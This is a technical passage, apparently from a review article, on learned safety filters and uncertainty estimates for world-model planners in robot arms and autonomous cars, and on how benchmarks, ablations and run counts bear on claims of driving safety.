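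Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data were 1,000 expert drives that never came dangerously close to an obstacle and 50 random drives. The latent filter without an uncertainty term classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe's safety policy kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the other filter. The advantage appeared only in these difficult cases, as the rates over all starting states were 97% and 98%.

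The advantage also depended on having few dangerous examples. Without any random drives, UNISafe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 84%, while the other filter had 50%, no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

In the next simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 starting positions.

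| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty combined | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and completed more attempts than the unfiltered policy. Using combined uncertainty reduced failures slightly more but left over a quarter of attempts unfinished, much as a planner freezes when it penalizes ordinary unpredictability. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, UNISafe failed in 22% of attempts, compared with 49% for the filter without uncertainty and 52% for the unfiltered policy.

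Seo and colleagues then used a real robot arm to remove blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. Every replay came from a failed attempt, so the test does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a safe attempt.

### A slippery zone that the ensemble didn't recognize

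UNISafe depends on the ensemble disagreeing when the model is wrong. Cao and Bansal tested a case in which the ensemble did not disagree. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives around an obstacle, then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5, so the car moved farther in each step than the model predicted.

Three earlier filters let the car crash. The latent filter without uncertainty could not adapt. In UNISafe, disagreement among the networks stayed below the threshold until the collision, because they had all learned the normal speed and made similar predictions. The third, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the value network's output exceeds its training target. This difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. It measures whether the value network is consistent with itself, which it can be even when it reflects a wrong model.

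Cao and Bansal's filter measures the model's errors directly. At each step it does the following:

1. It encodes the new observation as $z_t$ and measures its distance from the code the model had predicted, $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$.
2. It adds this error to a record of past errors and uses adaptive conformal inference to update a radius $q$.
3. It predicts the next code $\hat z_{t+1}$ for the action that the ordinary policy proposes.
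4. It searches all codes within the radius of this prediction for the one with the lowest value:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le \min(q,\,q_{\max})}V(z).$$

5. It uses $\bar V$ instead of $V$ in the switching rule.

Suppose the predicted code has a value of 0.6, and the value falls by at most 0.3 per unit of latent distance. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest possible value is 0.45, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 allows the action. If large errors raise the radius to 2, the lowest possible value is 0 and the safety policy takes over. The limit on the radius, $q_{\max}$, comes from separate calibration drives and keeps the search close to the predicted code, although some of the codes searched may still not match any real scene. The radius starts at this limit because the filter has no recent errors yet.

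In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The experiment makes clear why the other filters failed, but it includes only illustrative runs and no crash rates.

The main comparisons used robot arms. In simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an undisturbed world model, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When the researchers changed the length of the model's time step or delayed its camera images, the new filter succeeded most often and had far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter without uncertainty. UNISafe failed even less often but left many attempts unfinished, because it repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and stalled.

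Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the recording contained a sudden jerk, only the new filter and UNISafe still did so reliably. When the model received images that were ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

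The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. This would fit into the tenth of a second between a car's planning cycles if the planner left enough time.

### What the coverage theorem does not promise

Cao and Bansal prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ over new drives like the calibration drives,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb 1\big[e_t>\min(q_t,q_{\max})\big]\ \le\ \alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

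The left side is the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. On the right, $\alpha$ is the target for the adaptive radius, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ allows for errors beyond $q_{\max}$, and the last term shrinks as the drive gets longer.

With the simulated arm's settings, $\alpha=0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the right side is $0.3+17/T$. The theorem therefore allows errors outside the radius in up to 47% of the first 100 steps (ten seconds) and up to 30% of steps in the long run. For the real arm, the long-run limit is 45%, and it holds with a probability of only 75%.

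These percentages are not collision rates, and the theorem does not limit how often the car collides. The theorem holds on average over time, so errors can still occur at the most critical moment. Even when the true code lies within the radius, the value network may rate it wrongly because the network learned from the same world model. The gradient-descent search may also miss the worst code. The calibration drives must resemble the current drive, but the filter's interventions may create situations that those drives do not contain. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this last problem and state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

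The filter also detects an error only after it has begun. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 30 metres from an obstacle when it reaches ice. On a dry road it could stop in 25 metres, so the filter would not have intervened earlier. If the ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres. The filter would detect the error within a tenth of a second, but braking could no longer prevent the crash. Avoiding it requires a warning before the car reaches the ice, for instance from the outside temperature or other vehicles.

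### Hazards missing from the latent code

A filter that takes the planner's latent code as input can't respond to anything the encoder has dropped. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the consequences in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal past walls and a block whose location changes with each attempt. The camera images show the block, but the ball's position and velocity readings contain no information about it.

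The researchers compared filters that read three different codes. They used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other.

| Code used by the filter | Dangerous actions accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs distinguished |
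|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's code | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 0% |
| Planner's code trained on safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 10% |
| Separate code trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 86% |

All three filters met the 2% limit to within the measurement error, but the first accepted over 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Most dangerous actions involved walls, and a filter can reject those using the ball's position, so the overall rate stayed low despite the poor results for the block. A filter in a car could meet its overall limit while accepting many of the actions that endanger pedestrians. A builder can set a separate threshold for pedestrians, but at a limit of 2% this requires at least 49 held-out dangerous examples involving them. If the latent code doesn't represent pedestrians, the filter will meet that limit by refusing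 most safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues also measure how many safe actions a filter would have to reject because the code doesn't separate them well enough from dangerous ones. They group recorded actions into cells with similar codes and similar actions, then count the safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all of these safe actions to reject every recorded dangerous one. Safe actions in shared cells made up 96 to 97% of all safe actions with the planner's code and 44 to 46% with the separate code. The real filters rejected fewer because a trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell.

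Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all attempts ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the separate code, it also reached 72%, and the contact rate fell to 7%. With the planner's own code, the contact rate fell to 4%, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals because the filter kept stopping it.

These results favour giving the filter its own encoder, but they come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and a planner that searches for high scores may propose actions on which the filter is wrong more often.

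### A fallback that is itself learned

In the filters of Nakamura, Seo, Cao and their colleagues, the safety policy learns from the same world model as the value network. If the model underestimates braking distances, the value network approves an action too late and the safety policy also brakes too gently. As a partial safeguard, UNISafe halts the robot and waits for a person if even the safety policy's action leads to high disagreement. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

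Mootz and colleagues instead use a fixed rule that brakes the ball to a standstill. They call a state recoverable if braking from it avoids every contact and ends with the ball at rest. After one braking step from a recoverable state, the remaining steps still avoid contact, so the new state is recoverable too. The ball can therefore leave the recoverable states only if the filter accepts a dangerous action. In all 2,500 braking runs they checked, the ball stopped and had no later contact.

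The argument works because nothing else in the maze moves. In traffic, a car can brake perfectly and still be hit from behind, so whether a state is recoverable also depends on how other drivers react. The assumptions about those reactions are at least explicit in the rule-based planners described earlier, and a developer can test these assumptions separately from the world model.

The ordinary policy must also be able to continue after an intervention. Cao and Bansal say many of their attempts went unfinished because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume from where the safety policy left the arm.

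### Tests on cars

Learned reachability filters have controlled full-size cars, but mainly in racing and similar driving. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter designed to keep an electric car between the edges of a marked track on a closed test surface. Its value network takes the track's shape and the road's friction as inputs. The network learned from a known physical model of the car rather than a latent world model.

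The filter doesn't switch abruptly between two policies. It tests 129 possible commands and chooses the one closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$V(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ \max\{(1-\gamma\,\Delta t)\,V(x_t),\ 0\},$$

with $\gamma=3$. Here $\gamma$ is not a discount factor but sets how fast the value may fall. With a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.05 seconds, for example, the value may drop by at most 15% per step, so the car can approach the edge only gradually. If no command qualifies, a learned recovery policy takes over.

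A professional driver tried to leave the track at speeds up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car stayed within the limits in every session. The car also stayed within the limits when an automatic racing controller drove it.

This filter takes friction as an input, so it can allow for a slippery road before the car begins to slide, but only if the friction estimate is good. In simulation, with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 43% of trials when the filter's estimate was 0.20 too high and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimating was much worse than underestimating. The car left the track in 73% of trials when the filter assumed 0.92 and in 17% when it assumed 0.52. The real car stayed on the track with assumed values from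 0.80 to 1.00, but Sahin and colleagues did not test it with the larger errors that had caused failures in simulation.

The road was dry throughout, and the limit applied only to the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the edge without violating the limit.

Two related studies also come from racing. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter mainly on trajectories that only just avoid a violation, where it most needs to be accurate. In tests in a car that shares control with its driver, the filter took about 3 milliseconds to compute. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that takes a bird's-eye image of the track as input. The filter was developed in simulated racing, where the controller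 crashed in about half of the tests without it, and then transferred to a small remote-controlled car on a new track.

The filters of Sahin, Feng and their colleagues have to keep a vehicle within the fixed edges of a track. During a merge, the margin also depends on whether the van driver yields, so we can infer little from these results about how well a latent filter would work there.

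## Testing whether the planner makes driving safer

A builder who adds an uncertainty estimate, a latent search or a safety filter must still show that the car drives more safely with it. The tests that need the fewest resources come first, because a fault in the uncertainty score or the world model makes every later result hard to interpret. Before testing begins, the builder should also write down which results would stop the work, since a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

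| Stage | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty score | Error that remains after removing the most uncertain predictions | The score works no better than the car's speed, or stays low in a new condition while errors rise |
| 2. Rollouts | Share of collisions that the model predicts as safe; predicted and actual return | Missed collisions exceed the risk limit, or more search lowers the actual return |
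| 3. Closed loop | At-fault collisions and completed trips, with and without the new part | Collisions don't fall, or fall only because the car completes fewer trips |
| 4. Unfamiliar scenes | Collisions, and how many had an alarm early enough to act on | The planner does worse than its fallback, or crashes without an alarm |
| 5. Vehicle | Late planning cycles, braking errors, interventions by the safety driver | Any contact, or any intervention that no alarm preceded |

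### The uncertainty score and the rollouts

The first stage needs only recordings. The builder removes the most uncertain predictions and checks how much error remains, as in the comparison on Argoverse 2. Position errors tend to grow with speed, so an uncertainty score that merely followed speed would flag many of the largest errors and could do well in this test. Comparing predictions made at similar speeds removes this effect. The builder then repeats the test in a condition missing from the training data, such as rain.

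The second stage tests rollouts of the planner's own actions, because recorded actions cover only what human drivers chose to do. A simulator independent of the world model supplies the actual outcomes. The number of collisions the model may miss depends on how often the planner proposes dangerous plans. If 20% of proposals would end in a collision and the model predicts a safe outcome for 5% of these, then 1% of all proposals are dangerous plans that look safe.

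Increasing the number of candidates a planner tests can reveal whether it is exploiting errors in its model. Suppose a planner tests 64, 256 and then 1,024 candidates per cycle. Its predicted return rises from 8.0 to 9.1 and then 10.4, but its return in the simulator rises from 7.6 to 7.9 and then drops to 6.8. Beyond 256 candidates, the extra search mostly finds trajectories whose return the model overestimates, so using a faster computer to test more candidates would make the car drive worse.

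### What the main benchmarks measure

Displacement error is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. A plan that crashes can score better on it than a safe one. If the human passed a parked car on the left, a safe plan that passes on the right may be 3 metres from the human's path, while a plan that clips the parked car is only 1 metre from it. Displacement error is also a weak test of scene understanding. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration once matched the best planners on nuScenes.

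NAVSIM takes one four-second plan, simulates how the car would follow it among replayed traffic, and calculates

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. An at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area can reduce the whole score to zero. But a plan that makes no progress can still earn 58 points out of 100 under this formula. Recorded human drives score 94.8, and plans that simply keep the current velocity score 21.6.

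NAVSIM's second version adds factors for traffic lights and driving direction to the score. The planner must also make a second plan, using images rendered in advance near where the human driver was four seconds later. Its errors still can't carry it far from the human's route. Scores depend on the version of the scoring software. The latent planner DriveFuture scored 86.4 with the original code and 89.9 with the corrected code, a larger difference than many published improvements.

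The nuPlan benchmark has an open-loop mode and closed-loop modes with replayed or reacting traffic. It gives the planner the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so it does not test for perception errors.

Bench2Drive runs the planner in closed loop on 220 short CARLA routes, with traffic that reacts to the car. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route scores 60, more than the 50 for a car that stops safely halfway, so the driving score can't replace the collision rate as a measure of safety.

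The software around the planner can also change the result. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces a planner's steering with steering toward the next point on the route. Disabling this override on a ten-route subset lowered the driving score of one planner, UniAD, from 53.4 to 19.8 but barely changed the score of another, VAD. A baseline that used no sensors and drove toward the route points at 5 metres per second scored 48.6.

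Newer simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey reconstruct real streets from recordings and render the view from wherever the car has driven. Their images are more realistic than CARLA's, but their scores also need a baseline for comparison. According to *LaWanle*, a replay of the human drive scores 0.88 on HUGSIM scenarios without inserted vehicles but only 0.15 on scenarios with them, because the replay can't react to those vehicles.

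### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for eight planners. The rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.90, where 1 means both rank the planners in the same order. NAVSIM's progress component had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight planners. In a separate set of seven planners, displacement error had no reliable relation to the driving score. The paper reports this correlation as −0.36, although the values in its table give −0.14.

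The high overall correlation doesn't show that NAVSIM predicts safety, since Bench2Drive's driving score combines collisions with route completion. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision, road and time-to-collision scores on NAVSIM but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Penalties for slow driving can't explain the lower rank, although the paper cites them as the cause, because the Bench2Drive protocol used for this comparison leaves them out of the driving score.

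Open-loop scores can also be misleading when comparing versions of a single design. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a planner from different points in training. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, while those with better progress scores drove better. The paper suggests that the mismatch arises because replayed traffic does not react to the planner as real drivers would. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the planner with the largest displacement error was also the worst in closed loop, but the best open-loop planner did not rank first in closed loop. Open-loop tests can therefore help eliminate weak planners, but they are a poor basis for choosing the safest of several strong ones.

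### Latent planners in closed loop

WA-JEPA, which predicts future scene codes and the car's trajectory together, has one of the best published NAVSIM results among latent planners. *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 91.7 on the standard scenes of NAVSIM's second version, compared with 89.9 for DriveFuture and 89.3 for Latent-WAM. It also reports 0.446 on HUGSIM, the highest score in its comparison.

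*LaWanle* tested WA-JEPA and other planners on 269 turns at junctions. A planner passed if it completed the turn without being at fault in a collision, leaving the road or stalling.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
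| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On AlpaSim, the four planners rank in the reverse of their NAVSIM order. Garage is clearly ahead, but the other three are too close together to rank with confidence. On turns within NAVSIM, all four succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, even under a stricter rule. In closed loop, small heading errors inside the junction often decided the outcome. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry made WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44 turns that it otherwise passed.

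Most failures involved leaving the road, stalling or missing the turn, and only about a tenth were collisions with other vehicles. The results therefore show a lack of basic driving skill more than a danger in traffic. The study didn't test the effect of uncertainty estimates.

### Unfamiliar scenes and sudden hazards

A builder can use accident records to choose scenes for the fourth stage. *Centaur* (2025), for example, selected difficult NAVSIM scenes using the US road safety agency's categories of situations that precede crashes. CARNOVEL tests a different kind of unfamiliarity by using new road layouts.

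Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to explain. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images of 3,228 NAVSIM scenes, at a point the human driver reached half a second to two seconds later. It then compared the plans for the original and edited images and checked both against the inserted object.

Two of the six models, DriveWAM and SimWAM, build on networks trained to predict video. When a stationary car was two seconds ahead, showing it in the camera images raised the share of safe plans by only 5.6 percentage points for DriveWAM and 2.3 for SimWAM. For a standing pedestrian, the gains were 2.1 and 0.7 points. The objects were easy to see: a standard detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The test uses only one plan per scene, so a car that replans might still brake later, but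 it has little time with a hazard this close. Brief extra training on edited scenes taught another of the six models to brake, even for objects it had not seen before.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) proposes measuring the point at which a planner's behaviour changes. For example, a builder could move a parked van 10 centimetres further into the lane on each run. If one planner starts to fail at 60 centimetres and another at a metre, that difference is more informative than two crash counts. The builder should also record whether the uncertainty score rises before the planner starts to fail.

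### Isolating the cause of an improvement

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Comparing four versions of the planner can test the claims separately.

| Version | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty term | Does the term change the driving at all? |
| Shuffled uncertainty scores | Does it help to know which plans are doubtful, or only to be more cautious? |
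| Search over acceleration and steering | Do the latent codes improve the search? |
| Simpler planner with equal computing time | Does the gain come from extra computation? |

Shuffling the uncertainty scores gives each plan a score computed for another. The average penalty stays the same, but its size no longer depends on the plan. If the collision rate is 4% without the penalty, 2.2% with shuffled scores and 2% with the real ones, nearly all of the improvement comes from general caution. Shuffling among the candidates for one scene tests whether the score helps to choose between plans. Exchanging scores between scenes tests whether the score rises in unfamiliar situations, which matters if it triggers a fallback.

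In *LaWanle*, rotating each plan to correct the car's heading error fixed 20 of 42 failed turns on Odyssey. The control, which applied the same rotation in a random direction, fixed only one, so the gain came from the information about the error.

A test of the latent search should compare it with a direct search over accelerations and steering, using the same world model, reward and safety limits for both. It should also include a direct search restricted to the range of recorded driving. Otherwise, the latent planner may do better simply because its decoder excludes jerky manoeuvres.

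Equal computing time matters because a single model could test about 1,280 candidates in the time an ensemble of five needs for 256. Equal training time matters too. In *LaWanle*, extra training with new data appeared to improve turns on Odyssey, but the same amount of extra training without new data produced most of the gain.

Leaderboards compare complete systems, so they provide none of these controls. On NAVSIM's difficult scenes, DriveFuture, by Hong and colleagues, scores about 20 points higher than World4Drive, another latent planner, which scored 34.9. But DriveFuture also has a larger image network, and without its separate trajectory scorer it does no better than World4Drive. Removing all safety mechanisms at once, as Chu and colleagues did, also doesn't show which mechanisms helped.

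### How many runs are enough

If each run has a collision probability $p$, the probability of no collision in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a collision, a rate of 1% therefore remains possible. One collision in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

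Human drivers are far safer than that. The United States has roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 800,000 kilometres. If a car has to merge into dense traffic once every 100 kilometres, a 1% collision rate per merge means a crash every 10,000 kilometres from merging alone. Lowering the bound to one crash per 800,000 kilometres would take 24,000 merges without a collision, and would leave no allowance for crashes from any other cause.

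Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 130 million kilometres. A car would have to drive about 400 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than this. At 50 kilometres per hour, day and night, a single car would need about 900 years. Simulation can cover the distance faster, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents real crashes.

Comparing two planners also takes many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 runs per planner. Detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% requires about 23,500. Testing both planners on the same scenes can reduce these numbers, because the planners' results differ only in scenes where exactly one of them crashes. If the new planner avoids ten of the old one's crashes and adds two of its own, a difference this large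 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If it avoids nine and adds three, the figure is 15%.

The runs must also be independent. The HUGSIM part of the turning test has 99 turns with eight starts each, or 792 runs, but they come from only 22 places. WA-JEPA's 68% success rate there has a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 83%. About 33 independent runs would give an interval of similar width. Repeating a scene with different random seeds shows how much the result varies, but it doesn't replace testing at new places. A builder should also fix the seeds in advance, as in NavSafe-∞, a benchmark of safety-related events described in *AutoAgent0* (2026).

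### Why progress belongs beside collisions

A planner that often freezes can look safer than it is. Suppose planner A attempts 100 merges, completes 96 and crashes in four. Planner B also attempts 100, but completes 38, crashes in two and waits indefinitely in the other 60. B crashes half as often per attempt, but it crashes 5.3 times for every 100 merges it completes, compared with 4.2 for A. A report should give separate figures for collisions, completed trips and attempts where the planner froze, along with speed relative to nearby traffic.

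A planner can also score well on comfort by standing still. Across eight planners, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between Bench2Drive's comfort score and the time a car spent stationary. VAD had the highest comfort score and was stationary 48% of the time. When they measured comfort over distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

Better progress can also raise a planner's overall score even when it collides more often. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a new way of selecting trajectories raised the overall score on AlpaSim and reduced departures from the road, but the collision rate rose slightly. Judged by the overall score alone, the planner would have looked safer in every respect.

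### Keeping the evaluator independent

A planner should not be evaluated in the world model it was trained in, because it has selected actions that exploit the model's errors. Suppose 100 plans each have a true return of 0, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted return will be about 2.5 on average. Evaluating that plan again in the same model still gives about 2.5, while a model with independent errors gives 0 on average. More test runs in the original model would reduce random variation but not this bias.

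A second model doesn't solve the problem if it learned from the same recordings or uses the same encoder. *FlowSim* (2026) describes a simulator that makes testing much faster by predicting a planner's scene codes without rendering images. The simulator learns from codes that the planner's own encoder produces, so it also lacks any information that the encoder drops. A collision check should therefore use the simulator's separate description of the scene, which lists the road users explicitly.

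The choice of benchmark can also favour a planner. Developers had trained five of the models in *LaWanle*, or reported results for them, on one of the three benchmarks. On average, these models passed 64% of the turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. Some had never trained on its scenes, but their developers may have chosen the version that scored best on it. DreamerAD's reward labels likewise came from the NAVSIM scoring software that later graded it. A builder should keep at least one simulator and one set of places out of all training and tuning, and use them only for the final test.

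### From the simulator to the road

In the fifth stage, the planner first runs in a real car without controlling it, while a person drives. This tests its computing time and predictions on real sensor data. The car then drives itself on a closed track with soft dummies, where the builder can add small heading errors, delayed images and wet surfaces. The last step is supervised driving on public roads. When the safety driver intervenes, the builder should replay the situation in an independent simulator to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, because an intervention doesn't prove that a crash was coming.

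The overall crash rate of cars already on the road can't show whether an uncertainty estimate or a latent planner made them safer, because sensors, maps, speed limits and the choice of roads also affect the rate. To support a claim that either one improved safety, a company would have to publish the uncertainty score's missed alarms, the rule for switching to a fallback, and results on the same scenes with and without the uncertainty term.

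Outsiders can run some of these tests if a company releases its model, as with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. *LaWanle* tested openpilot's lane-keeping model from September 2026, which passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. The model isn't designed to turn at junctions, so this result doesn't count against the product. The pass rate rose to 76% after the researchers retrained 5% of the model's parameters, partly on situations it had reached through its own driving. The retrained model reached 56% on Odyssey and 47% on HUGSIM, where it had not trained.
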